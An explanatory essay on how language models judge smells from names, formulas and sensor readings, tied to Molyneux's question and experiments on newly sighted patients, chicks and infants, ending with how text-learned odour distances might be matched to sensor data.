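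The same thing happened with strength, where every configuration missed 27 pairs. People rated hexan-2-one at 72.4 for strength and pyrazine at 20.8, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3 all chose pyrazine. Some close relatives of pyrazine are known for being potent, including the one that gives bell peppers their smell, and this may have misled the models. The question was also somewhat unfair, because the strength of a smell depends on how dilute the sample is, and that wasn't given in the prompt.

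When models rated smells numerically, their best correlations with people's ratings were about 0.60 for pleasantness and 0.55 for strength, but only about 0.35 for the similarity of mixtures. The result for strength came close to that of systems built specially to predict smell.

### Compound names and structural formulas

Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the compound's name and once with its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of letters and symbols. All 21 model configurations did better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. Both forms identify the same molecule, so a system that worked out smells from structure should do about equally well with either. The researchers conclude that models mostly recall what people have written about a named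 compound.

Carvone shows how much can depend on recall. It comes in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. (R)-carvone smells of spearmint and (S)-carvone of caraway. Their structures in SMILES are:

- (R)-carvone: `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`
- (S)-carvone: `CC1=CC[C@@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`

The only difference is one extra @, which records how the groups around a single carbon atom are arranged. The two forms have the same atoms, bonds and boiling point, so no rule such as "compounds with this group smell minty" can separate them. The nose can tell them apart because its receptors are also asymmetric and fit the two forms differently. Without data on receptors, someone can only know which form has which smell by having read it.

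A model given the name "(R)-carvone" can recall that it smells of spearmint, a fact chemists have written down many times. Given only the formula, the model has to notice that it contains one @ rather than two, work out that this means the R form, and then recall the same fact. A mistake at any step can lead it to answer caraway instead of spearmint. Even a correct answer from the formula wouldn't show that the model had worked out the smell from the molecule's shape.

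This makes the strongest models' results hard to interpret. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept more than 95% of their scores when they received formulas. They may understand structure better than weaker models, or just be better at translating formulas into names. Compounds that nobody has written about would be a cleaner test.

Other results in the study also suggest that the models rely on recall. Extra reasoning raised scores by no more than about 2 points, although it helps a great deal on tests of general chemistry. Models did best at picking the word "sulfurous", which they can infer from sulphur atoms, and fairly well with "floral" and "fruity". They did very badly with "spicy", which no single chemical group indicates. The word applied to nine of the compounds, and 11 of the 21 configurations never chose it for any of them. The researchers traced two successes to the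 compound's name. In one, the model linked 1,2-dihydroperillaldehyde to perillaldehyde, and perillaldehyde to cumin.

### Why mixtures defeat the models

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26% on mixtures, about what guessing would give. Models seem to judge how similar two mixtures smell by how many molecules they share. When two similar-smelling mixtures shared nine molecules, about 85% of the answers were right, but when they shared two or fewer, almost none were. Counting shared molecules fails badly because different molecules can produce similar smells. Nine of the 25 pairs that people found strongly similar shared no molecules.

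In one of these strongly similar pairs, the mixtures shared two of their 13 ingredients. Claude Opus 4.6 described each ingredient sensibly, but called the mixtures "slightly dissimilar" because the overlap was only about 15% and one of them contained a sulphurous compound. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), it put them 0.62 apart, while people's judgments put them 0.23 apart. The model could describe each ingredient but had no good way to combine those descriptions into one smell.

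The question about foods also lists ingredients, as many as 88 for chocolate, but models do well on it. Food chemists have published which compounds occur in foods such as melon, so a model that has read their work can match the list to the food without combining anything.

### Asking in 21 languages

Because languages differ so much in how they describe smells, Makri and colleagues translated the 138-word task into 21 languages and gave it to seven models. Average scores were highest in English, followed by French, Spanish and Russian. Scores in Korean, Chinese and Swahili were among the lowest.

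Combining the answers did help. Each word got one vote for every language in which a model chose it. The votes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen word that applies has more votes than a randomly chosen word that doesn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.778 with the three Germanic languages and 0.828 with all 21 languages. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.864 with all the languages, and pooling all seven models raised this to 0.896.

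The researchers suggest that different languages hold complementary knowledge about smell. That may be true, but more votes would probably help anyway, because one answer either includes a word or doesn't, while 21 answers can give it a score from 0 to 21. To show that the languages themselves contribute something, the 21 languages would have to beat 21 separate answers in English, but the researchers compared them with groups of three or four languages.

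The result also has little bearing on the research on smell vocabularies, which concerned languages such as Jahai that have abstract smell words of their own. The benchmark used an English word list translated by GPT-5.2, so a Swahili prompt expressed English distinctions in Swahili. Neither Jahai nor Thai was among the 21 languages. The correct answers were also English labels, which gives English an advantage.

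A fairer test would need smell words that people in each country use. The Swedish research foundation RJ (2025) is funding a Stockholm University project to collect such words and ratings for 60 odours in 20 countries.

### Imagined smells and real ones

Language models' judgments of which smells are alike may reflect how people think about smells rather than how they perceive them. Kurfalı, Herman and colleagues compared several models with three sets of human ratings in *Investigating the relation between Semantic Space and Olfactory Perceptions using Language Models*. The first was Andrew Dravnieks's atlas, which records how well each word in a long list fits each of many odours. For the second, people smelled pairs of odours and rated how similar they were. For the third, people only imagined the odours.

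Large language models of the time, such as ChatGPT, matched human ratings of imagined smells better than ratings of perceived ones. Older, much simpler embeddings could also resemble human ratings if the researchers trained them on text they had screened for smell words.

The full study followed in 2025. It covered three generations of language models in nearly 200 configurations, according to *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (2026). The oldest models, such as Word2Vec, give each word one fixed list of numbers. BERT adjusts the list to the sentence, and models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generate text. Makri and colleagues report that GPT-4o did particularly well where people had judged odor similarity from words.

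This is roughly what one would expect, because a person who imagines lemon and pine starts from the same two words as the model. A person who sniffs two jars may not recognise either smell, as happened with Engen's artificial lemon smell. A high correlation with imagined smells therefore shows that a model has learned people's ideas about smells, but it is weaker evidence about how similar the smells are when people sniff them.

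In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the jar test. Forty people sniffed scents from a set of 20 essential oils and extracts and described them aloud without naming them. An OpenAI model turned each description into an embedding, and the system guessed the scent whose embedding was closest. It had up to three guesses per round, and people could refine their description after a wrong one. The system found the right scent in 22 of 80 rounds, or 27.5%. Three different random guesses would succeed 15% of the time.

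The system identified lemon every time but never identified rosemary. When one person described rosemary as a very green and fresh plant that you'd use for stew or chicken, it guessed eucalyptus. It was strongly biased towards peppermint, which it guessed 30 times in 213 attempts. When people instead described how one scent differed from another, and the system had five guesses, it succeeded in 60 of 160 rounds. Random guessing would succeed in about a quarter of the rounds.

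The design made the task harder than necessary. The system compared people's descriptions with short catalogue entries. The entry for rosemary, for example, gave its Latin name and chemical registry number but nothing about its smell. An embedding model also only measures how similar texts are, whereas a chat model could work out which herbs people put in stew. The 27.5% is therefore a poor guide to what today's models can do. The score also depends on how well untrained English speakers describe smells, which they don't find easy.

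### From descriptions to molecules and back

More recent work has looked at whole descriptions and real foods. In *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (March 2026), Mascart, Tran and colleagues collected written descriptions of the smells of 10,124 molecules. Some molecules had independent descriptions from two or three catalogues, which gave 4,324 pairs to compare. The researchers trained a small network to score how closely two descriptions match in smell. Two people's descriptions of the same molecule scored 0.58 on average, while descriptions of two random molecules scored 0.25. A machine that describes smells as well as a person should therefore score about 0.58 against human descriptions.

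They then gave Llama 3.3 the formulas of molecules and asked for descriptions. These descriptions were the worst they tested, and adding more than 50 worked examples to the prompt didn't help. Makri and colleagues found that the same model was the weakest with formulas, so a stronger model might have done better here.

Models seem to do better with things that people write about often. In *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model, the names of about 1,200 foods and asked for ten adjectives describing the smell of each. They tested whether a database of the molecules each food gives off, 8,503 in all, could be used to predict which foods the model would describe in similar terms.

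Counting shared molecules gave a correlation of 0.29 on foods held back for testing. The researchers then gave each molecule a list of numbers, represented each food by the average of its molecules' lists, and adjusted the lists until foods with similar descriptions had similar averages. This raised the correlation to 0.55. For pairs of foods with no molecules in common, where the count is always zero, the correlation was 0.43.

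The adjusted lists contained no chemistry beyond which molecule occurs in which food, but molecules with similar lists tended to have similar descriptions in perfumery catalogues that the researchers hadn't used for training. Among the 20 molecules whose positions were most reliable, the correlation was 0.57. Descriptions of smell and taste matched the catalogues better than descriptions of texture, colour or appearance. The food's name alone predicted similarity from molecules about as well, but it matched the catalogues much less closely. So when the model writes about the smell of a food, it seems to draw on something specific to smell and taste.

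Nobody smelled the foods, though, so the experiment shows that the model's descriptions fit the chemistry, not that people would agree with them. The researchers also found that Llama's answers varied more from one attempt to the next for single molecules than for foods. They suggest this is because foods appear in recipes, reviews and ordinary conversation, while a single compound may appear only in a few entries that pair its name with a label.

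Chen and colleagues, whose neck-worn device mixes smells on request, tested the opposite direction, from words to odours. Their language model turned a description into proportions of 12 base odours, from citrus and floral to smoky and savoury. In a study with 60 people and 50 everyday smells, participants smelled the real thing, then chose the best match from three artificial smells, and were right more often than chance. The model's blends did about as well as those by human experts, and removing the model's examples of earlier blends that people had rated made little difference.

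People could choose correctly just by noticing that a blend containing citrus and vanilla was more like an orange than like blue cheese or garlic, even if they didn't find it convincing. The researchers had also given the model a written description of each base odour. Human feedback such as "less sweet" made the blends more similar to their targets, so people could still use smell to correct what the model had learned from text.

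### Models that receive a molecule's structure

Systems designed for smell learn to predict the words people use to describe a molecule's smell. The best known is the Principal Odor Map of 2023, which treats a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. The Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* reports that the map characterised 500,000 potential scent molecules. The map also found dozens of pairs with very different structures but similar smells, the kind of case where the language models failed with mixtures. It could also predict the strength of a smell, though its developers hadn't trained it to. Mascart and colleagues note that its descriptions were better than those of the median person on a panel.

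The map still depends on language, since it was trained on catalogues in which people had described the smells of molecules. But it also has thousands of examples that pair each description with the molecule's full structure, which ordinary text does not provide, and a design that can use that structure. It can therefore describe the odor of a molecule that nobody has smelled.

Mascart and colleagues built a similar system called CIRANO, which feeds a molecule's structure into GPT-2, the old language model that Bender and Koller tested with their bear question. They left GPT-2 unchanged and trained only a small network that translates structures into its embeddings. CIRANO's descriptions scored 0.51 against human ones, fairly close to the 0.58 between two people. They also scored well above those of Llama 3.3, a far more capable language model. Part of the advantage may be style, because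 CIRANO had learned from thousands of catalogue entries, while Llama was prompted with no examples or 50. The result still suggests that a better link to the molecule can matter more than a better command of language.

Models may not need smell labels to learn the link between chemical structure and smell. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (Taleb, Vasco and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks of the same general type as language models, trained on chemical structures, had internal representations that aligned with human judgments of odours. Structural formulas therefore carry information about smell, but general-purpose language models seem to have made limited use of it.

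### What an electronic nose adds

A formula describes a pure compound that someone has already identified, while an electronic nose takes a reading from whatever is in the air. Researchers have begun to collect such readings on a larger scale, in datasets such as SmellNet and New York Smells. New York Smells contains 7,000 pairs of photographs and readings from libraries, parks and other places around the city. Each reading comes from 32 sensor channels and includes one sample taken near the object and one of the surrounding air.

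Tsonis, Wang and Kalogeiton (2026), in *What Images Cannot Say*, used this dataset to build SCENT, which learns to match sensor readings with pictures and words. A photograph may not show where a smell comes from, so they first used a model that reads images to describe the main object, its surroundings and any smells the scene suggested. They then trained a network to give each sensor reading an embedding close to those of its photograph and its description.

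In the test, SCENT ranked the possible matches for each reading. The right photograph was in the top five 23% of the time, compared with 20% for an earlier method that didn't use language. The right description was in the top five 12% of the time, compared with 8% or 9% for the earlier method adapted to text. With 936 recordings in the test set, random guessing would put the right match in the top five about 0.5% of the time. SCENT did far better than chance but was still unreliable, and its first choice of description was right only 3.3% of the time.

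The model's knowledge of smells, learned from text, helped the sensor system. In a simpler version that matched readings only with text, the right match was in the top five 8.8% of the time when the text named the object. Adding the surroundings raised this to 10.8%, and adding the suggested smells raised it to 12.4%. To check the suggestions, Tsonis and colleagues had another model compare them with a second photograph of the same scene from a different angle. It judged 98.6% of the descriptions plausible, but only 32.2% predicted something hidden in the first photograph and visible in the second.

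A text-only model can say that bananas smell sweet and that a metro entrance smells of metal and stale air. Only a sensor reading can show what is in the air at a particular entrance today, or whether one banana differs from the last in a way that nobody has described. However, readings drift over time and change with temperature and humidity, so a system may partly learn to recognise the sampling conditions. Gas sensors also don't respond to molecules in the same proportions as a human nose does.

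Mascart and colleagues recorded how the smell centres in the brains of two mice responded to 59 odours and matched the recordings to human descriptions of the same odours. They generated a description of each odour using a match worked out from the other 58. These descriptions scored 0.43 against what people had written, compared with 0.25 for random pairs and 0.51 for CIRANO. The mouse recordings therefore carry some of the information that people put into words, though the method relied on human descriptions to supply the words.

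## Molyneux's question and the experiments on it

A language model that had read about smells and then received a gas sensor would be roughly like someone who knew shapes only by touch and then gained sight. Philosophers have debated the second case since 7 July 1688, when the Irish scientist and politician William Molyneux described it in a letter to the philosopher John Locke. Molyneux wrote about optics, and his wife had lost her sight in the first year of their marriage.

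The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* quotes Molyneux's letter in full. A man born blind holds a globe and a cube of about the same size and is told which is which, so that he can easily distinguish them by touch. They are then put on a table, and the man gains his sight. Molyneux asked whether he could now tell which was which by sight, before touching them. He also asked whether the man could tell by sight, before stretching out his hand, that he couldn't reach them from 20 or 1,000 feet away.

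Locke never replied. Molyneux tried again in 1693 with a shorter version that left out the part about distance, and Locke printed it in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). In this version the man is an adult and both objects are made of the same metal.

### Why Locke and Berkeley said no

Molyneux thought the man would fail because he had learned how a globe and a cube feel, but not how what he feels corresponds to what he sees. He wouldn't know, for example, how a corner that had pressed unevenly on his hand would look. Locke agreed, but claimed only that the man couldn't tell which was which "at first sight" and "with certainty". Locke offered the case to readers as an example of how much they owe to experience without realizing it.

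The answer fitted awkwardly with Locke's theory that people get the idea of shape through both sight and touch. On that theory, a man who already had the idea of a cube would be expected to recognise one by sight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested that Locke meant only flat shapes are perceived through both senses.

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley pressed the same point in 1709 in *An Essay towards a new Theory of Vision*. If a felt square and a seen square were the same sort of thing, he argued, sight would only bring the man a familiar idea by "a new inlet", and he would know the cube at once. So either Locke and Molyneux were wrong about the man, or seen and felt shapes differ in kind. Berkeley concluded that they differ in kind. He argued that people can imagine joining a blue line to a red one to make one longer line, but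 can't imagine joining a line they see to a line they feel. This argument depends on what each reader can imagine, and Berkeley left readers to try it themselves.

On Berkeley's view, the man wouldn't understand the question. He had learned "cube" and "sphere" as names for things that resisted his hand, and nothing he now saw would resist his hand. Berkeley thought everybody uses the word "square" for both what we see and what we feel because what we see is a sign of what we could feel, and people often give a sign and the thing it stands for the same name. On his account, a seen square needn't resemble a felt one any more than the written word "square" does.

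### Leibniz and the eight corners

Gottfried Leibniz answered yes in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, his reply to Locke, provided that the man is told the two objects are the globe and the cube and has time to think. The man could then apply "rational principles" to what he had learned by touch. A globe's surface is the same everywhere, while a cube has eight points that stand out from the rest, so he could work out which is which by seeing which object has such points.

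This reasoning requires only that the man knows what the two candidates are and can notice, through either sense, that some places on an object differ from the places around them. A corner doesn't have to look the way it feels. But he couldn't tell a left glove from a right one by counting parts and comparing distances, because both gloves have the same parts at the same distances from one another.

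Ehli (2020), in *Leibniz and the Molyneux Problem*, warns against reading Leibniz as saying that the newly sighted man simply matches "even to the hand" with "even to the eye", because that would assume the link Molyneux was asking about. On Ehli's reading, Leibniz's answer depends on a distinction between images, which differ from sense to sense, and exact ideas, which consist of definitions. A blind person can learn geometry by touch, and a paralysed person can learn it by sight. They share no images, but their geometries agree, so Leibniz concluded that both must rest on the same ideas.

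Leibniz went further and claimed that if the man couldn't identify the cube, neither of these people could learn geometry. Ehli calls this argument puzzling because Leibniz doesn't justify the claim where he makes it. It seems possible for two people to share the definition of a cube even if neither could recognize a cube through a new sense.

The claim that blind and sighted people share a geometry is better supported. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025) asked blindfolded sighted adults and adults born blind to feel four-sided shapes and find the odd one out. Sighted people find this easier by eye when the shapes are regular, like squares and rectangles. The researchers conclude that this sensitivity to regularity develops without vision.

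Gallagher (2024), in *Molyneux and motor plasticity*, notes that scholars usually take Leibniz to have answered a different question, since Molyneux asked what the man could do by sight alone and Leibniz also let him reason. Leibniz himself remarked that he was closer to Locke and Molyneux than it first appeared. But only Leibniz's version of the question covers what the man could find out beyond what he would recognise at a glance.

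### Five patients in India

Doctors began to supply evidence in 1728, when the English surgeon William Cheselden described a boy of 13 whom he had treated for cataracts (clouded lenses). At first the boy thought that everything he saw was touching his eyes. Berkeley took this as confirmation of his views. Voltaire, Diderot and others thought it proved little, because a patient might need time to recover from surgery. In 1841 a Dr Franz showed a teenage patient the globe and the cube several days after treatment, and the patient called them a disc and a "quadrangular figure". These answers were closer to the truth than Berkeley would have expected, but the patient had described solid objects as flat shapes.

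According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the most discussed modern experiments is a 2011 study by Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues. Doctors in rich countries usually find and treat curable blindness in infancy, so the team recruited patients through Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India. The five patients were between 8 and 17 years old. Four had had dense cataracts in both eyes since birth, and one had clouded corneas. Before surgery, all five could tell light from dark and two could also tell which direction a bright light came from, but none could make out shapes.

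The researchers tested each patient within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye. They used 20 pairs of solid shapes from a children's set, which Connolly (2013) describes as enlarged Lego. At a distance of 30 centimetres, the shapes spanned 6 to 20 degrees of the visual field, and even the patient with the blurriest sight could resolve details of about half a degree. A patient felt or saw one shape, then had to pick it out from a pair, so guessing would give 50% correct answers.

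The five patients were right 98% of the time on average when they felt the first shape and then chose by touch, and 92% of the time when they saw it and then chose by sight. When they felt the shape and then chose by sight, the average fell to 58%, and none of them did reliably better than guessing.

If each patient went through all 20 pairs, 58% means about 58 right answers out of 100. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in fifteen. So the experiment shows that the patients lacked the easy recognition that sighted people have, but it could have missed a weak transfer from touch to sight.

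The team was able to retest three of the patients, with new shapes and no training in between. All three now did clearly better than guessing. The second test came five days after the first for one patient, seven days for another, and nearly five months for the third, so the evidence for learning "within days" comes from two people.

Held's team doubted that the patients had learned to see solid objects so quickly, because other studies suggest that this takes many months. They thought it more likely that the patients had learned to connect simpler features that both senses can pick up, such as corners, edges and curves. Leibniz had also relied on corners, though he expected the blind man to work out the connection by reasoning.

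### Whether the patients could see the shapes

Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, points out that patients could have passed the sight-to-sight test by matching the shapes' outlines or overall appearance, without seeing them as solid. That wouldn't help them recognise by sight something they had only held, since touch reveals the whole solid from every side. The patients were free to move their heads and eyes, but nobody recorded whether they did, so we don't know whether they looked at the shapes from more than one angle.

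Schwenkler supports the objection with an earlier study from Sinha's group. Between two weeks and three months after surgery, three patients looked at shaded images of simple solids such as cubes and pyramids, and saw several separate objects in each image. If Held's patients saw the blocks this way two days after surgery, their failure is weak evidence about whether sight and touch are linked.

Schwenkler suggests testing whether patients can identify each object from several angles, and placing the objects on a rotating platform. One patient who couldn't recognise still pictures of solids had identified them perfectly when they appeared to move. If patients still failed, researchers could simplify the shapes, either to the original cube and globe or to flat figures.

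Connolly rejects the rotating platform because movement helps only people who can use it to judge depth, and studies done months after surgery don't show that patients can do this in the first two days. Connolly prefers flat circles and squares, which patients would feel as raised lines on paper, so that trouble seeing depth couldn't explain a failure. People do find raised drawings hard to identify by touch, but the test needs only one or two simple figures. In *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, Cheng (2015) sees difficulties with this version too, but thinks they can be overcome.

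*Investigating what felt shapes look like* argues that whatever makes a shape easier to see also makes the answer easier to work out. A patient who matches a felt square to a seen one might have counted the corners, which would be a success for Leibniz but wouldn't show that the patient recognised the square by sight. Success with easy shapes is therefore ambiguous, as is failure with hard ones. The paper suggests that researchers could use speed to distinguish recognition from reasoning, because people usually recognise things faster than they can reason about them.

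### What patients can show about everyone else

Even a perfect test on newly sighted patients might not show how sight and touch are related in people who have always had both. Philosophers disagree about whether seen and felt shapes are connected by something in the experiences themselves or only by past association, just as we can recognise a friend's voice on the phone only because we have heard the friend speak before.

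In a 1985 paper, the philosopher Gareth Evans presented the dispute as an argument between two characters, V and B. V holds that someone who has learned the concept "square" by touch has good reason to apply it to a square on first seeing one. B thinks this person would still have to learn that the seen shape and the felt shape were the same. Evans didn't think a patient's success would prove V right. The sight of a square might call up the feel of one through inborn wiring, and the patient could then guess correctly but still doubt that the two were the same shape. Failure would be stronger evidence against V than success would be for V, provided that the patient could see well enough and had time to reflect.

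Green (2024), in *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch*, argues that this debate conflates two questions. The first is whether seen and felt shapes have a rational connection in people with normal sight, and the second is whether they must have one in any being that could see and feel shapes. Green calls the connection rational if someone who reasoned well, attended only to the shapes and made no mistakes couldn't coherently doubt that the seen and felt shapes were the same.

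Green thinks that newly sighted patients can't settle the question about people with normal sight, because the patients see and feel shapes differently. In one experiment, sighted people used either sight or touch to study objects made of blocks, and later had to recognise them. Turning the objects around made recognition worse when people used the same sense both times, but made no difference when they switched senses. This suggests that recognition across the senses relies on representations that stay much the same from different viewpoints, which the brain seems to form late in processing.

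Newly sighted people have particular trouble with late-stage visual processing. In one study, 11 such patients could spot an item that differed from the others in colour, size or flat shape, but did no better than guessing when it differed in solid shape. A man who lost his sight at three and regained it about forty years later recognised only a quarter of common objects. More than a decade later, he still couldn't match solid shapes seen from different angles.

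Blindfolded sighted people identify a square or triangle by touch faster when it is in its usual orientation, but people born blind are equally fast whichever way it is turned. Green infers that visual experience causes sighted people's touch to favour the usual orientations. The patients in Molyneux's test may therefore lack whatever connects the two senses in other people, in which case their failure wouldn't show that sighted people have no rational connection between sight and touch.

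Patients could still help answer the question about all possible perceivers. A single person would be a counterexample if they saw and felt the same square, reflected carefully, and could still coherently doubt that the seen and felt shapes were the same.

Green's evidence also suggests that Leibniz's reasoning could be sound and still fail in the first days after surgery, because the patient would be reasoning from the wrong features. Newly sighted people often can't tell the edge of an object from the edge of a shadow, and some have counted the shaded part of a ball as a separate object. Someone who sees a ball that way might find edges and corners on it that aren't there. This could explain why Held's patients failed even though they knew that one of the two shapes was the one they had just held, which is close to Leibniz's condition that somebody tell the man what he is looking at.

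### Chicks, bumblebees and babies

One way to avoid these difficulties is to test animals whose eyes and brains work normally but have never received any light. The economist Adam Smith made a similar argument in work published in 1795, citing the way newly hatched chicks and newborn foals and calves use their eyes as evidence against Berkeley. John Stuart Mill accepted that animals might have such abilities but denied that we can infer anything about humans from them.

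Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in complete darkness and kept each one there for at least 24 hours with either two smooth wooden cubes or two cubes with steel bolts sticking out a centimetre from the sides. Infrared recordings of other chicks in the same conditions showed that they spent well over half their time touching the cubes. The researchers then put each test chick in a lit arena for the first time, with a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy one in another, both behind mesh. The chicks needed no training because young chicks become attached to whatever they have grown up with and tend to approach it.

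Chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth cube, compared with 45% for chicks raised with bumpy cubes. The two groups already differed in the first minute, which is good evidence that something learned by touch can guide sight immediately. But the effect was modest, and the preference of the chicks raised with bumpy cubes was too weak to distinguish from chance on its own. The analysis also excluded 31 of the 103 chicks tested because they never approached either cube. Telling smooth from bumpy is easier than telling a cube from a globe, and the chicks may have responded only to how uneven the surface was.

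Cwyn Solvi's team reported in 2020 that bumblebees can find by sight a shape they know by touch. Versace and colleagues object that these bees were adults that had already seen and touched things at the same time, so they could have learned to connect the two senses before the experiment. The same objection applies to most other animals that have passed such tests, including the dolphins, fish and crabs listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

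The evidence from human infants is harder to assess. In 1979, Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton gave very young infants pacifiers of different shapes to suck, then showed them the shapes. The infants looked longer at the one they had felt in their mouths. Later researchers, including Daphne Maurer's team in 1999, had trouble reproducing the result. Arlette Streri and others have since reported transfer from hand to eye within the first few days of life, but those infants looked longer at the shape they hadn't held. Looking longer at either shape can count as recognition, so researchers need to allow for both outcomes when calculating how likely a result is by chance. Versace and colleagues add that even newborns have had some experience before the test.

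If the newborn results hold up, they needn't conflict with Held's. Parts of the visual system deteriorate when they receive no input early in life, so a patient who gains sight at 12 may have lost connections that a newborn has. Blindness also leaves lasting changes. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports that in people born with dense cataracts, sounds dampened the brain's first response to images an average of 14 years after they gained sight. Researchers therefore still dispute whether humans are born with a link between felt and seen shapes. The chick results make such a link more plausible, but chicks hatch with far more mature senses than human babies have.

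### How much experience the link needs

*Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a young Tibetan girl whom the researchers filmed from the moment she gained sight, after surgeons removed dense cataracts from both eyes. Within 24 minutes she was reaching for objects accurately. At 32 hours she recognised by sight an object she had held while looking at it, but she couldn't yet recognise an object by sight after only seeing it, or by touch after only touching it. The next day she could do both, and could also recognise by sight an object she had only held.

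The researchers infer that sight and touch are wired in advance so that a little experience can calibrate them. That fits the speed of her progress. But she was only one child, and it's odd that on the second day she failed with touch alone, a sense she had used all her life. Perhaps the task itself confused her. If so, she might have improved partly because she better understood what the researchers wanted.

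A more recent study, *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023), found success at about the same stage as Held's retests. The researchers worked with children at a hospital in Ethiopia. Two boys, aged 11 and 13, had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each felt a wooden block inside an opaque bag and pointed to the matching shape. Each was right 9 times out of 10, which would happen by guessing about 1% of the time. They succeeded even though they failed tests of depth perception that rely on using both eyes together.

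A third boy, born with a cataract in only one eye, got 6 out of 10. This is strange, because his other eye had normal sight and should have given him years of practice at connecting what he saw with what he felt. With only ten trials per child, the scores are too rough for fine comparisons. The researchers also couldn't test the boys earlier, so the study can't show whether they would have succeeded at first sight.

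Other links between the senses take longer to form. Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, asked people whose cataracts were removed years after birth to judge the size of objects they could both see and feel. Within weeks to months, they relied on each sense about as much as sighted people did. Some combined the two as efficiently as possible, but only after years, and their progress depended on how sharp their sight had become.

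Some links between touch and sight may never become quite normal in people who gain sight late. When sighted people cross their hands, they tend to make mistakes about which hand was touched, because they automatically connect a touch with a location in the space they see. People born blind don't make this mistake. Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, tested people whose childhood blindness had been reversed by surgery. They conclude that the connection becomes automatic only in people who could see early in life, though people who gain sight later may still be able to make it.

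Connecting sounds with shapes also seems to require visual experience. Most people match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* found no sign of this preference in blind people or in patients during their first few months of sight.

For shapes, the patients' results suggest failure in the first two days and usually success within about a week of ordinary life. During that week they saw and handled the same things, such as cups, food and their own hands. Held's team asked whether they would have learned as much by seeing some things and touching others, without ever doing both at once. None of these experiments can answer that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is hard to test because a newly sighted person probably needs practice with touch to learn to see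 shapes well, but that practice could also teach the person which sights go with which feelings.

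## Connecting what was learned from text to a new sense

Researchers can control which sensor readings are paired with which words when they train a model, whereas they couldn't control which sights newly sighted children experienced with which touches. Suppose a language model has learned from text how a few hundred smells relate, for example that cinnamon is closer to clove than to lemon. Engineers then connect a gas sensor. Its readings show that jar 12 resembles jar 40 and differs from jar 7, but not what any jar contains. An anchor is a known pairing of a reading with a name, such as someone saying that jar 12 holds cinnamon. Molyneux's question then becomes how many anchors the model needs before it can name the other jars.

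### Why distances may not settle the match

Suppose eight hues are evenly spaced around a circle: red, orange, yellow, lime, green, cyan, blue and purple. The distance between two hues is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round, so red is 1 from orange, 2 from yellow and 4 from green. A learner who knows the names and all the distances now sees eight unlabelled patches and finds the same distances among them.

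There are 40,320 ways to put eight names on eight patches. The learner can reject any that gets a distance wrong, such as one that puts "red" and "orange" three steps apart. This leaves sixteen, because "red" can go on any of the eight patches and the other names can then run clockwise or anticlockwise from it.

One anchor cuts the sixteen possible matches to two. If someone points out the red patch, the learner still can't tell which neighboring patch is orange and which is purple, because both are one step from red. A second anchor leaves a single match if it is any of the seven remaining hues except green, which doesn't help because it is four steps from red in both directions.

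The trouble comes from the symmetry of the circle. A model can match an asymmetric structure to sensor readings without any anchor. Suppose it has learned distances of 2 between cinnamon and clove, 5 between cinnamon and lemon, and 6 between clove and lemon. The sensor finds distances of 6 between jars A and B, 2 between B and C, and 5 between A and C. Jar B must be clove, because it belongs to both the closest pair and the most distant pair. That makes C cinnamon and A lemon.

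Comparing distances can never match two items to their names, though, because the one distance between them stays the same if the names are swapped. Leibniz avoided this problem with the globe and the cube by comparing the parts of each object instead.

An exact structure in *d* dimensions never needs more than *d* + 1 well-spread anchors. For example, someone who draws a map from a table of distances between towns can slide, turn or flip it without changing any distance. Three towns with known positions fix the map if they don't lie on one line. The hues need only two anchors because the centre of the circle stays in the same place in every correct match and acts as a third.

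Measured distances aren't exact. If the sensor had measured cinnamon and clove as almost equally far from lemon, a little noise would be enough to swap them. So a lopsided structure helps only if its irregularities are larger than the errors in both the text and the sensor.

### Scoring a match without any names

Researchers who look for such matches often use a measure called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

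GW = the smallest possible value of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² · Γ_ik · Γ_jl, summed over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*

Here D_ij is the distance between items *i* and *j* in one set, such as the smells a model knows from text, and D′_kl is the distance between items *k* and *l* in the other, such as the jars. Γ_ik is the share of the match's total weight on pairing *i* with *k*. The formula compares only distances, not names, and penalises a match when two items are close together in one set but their partners are far apart in the other.

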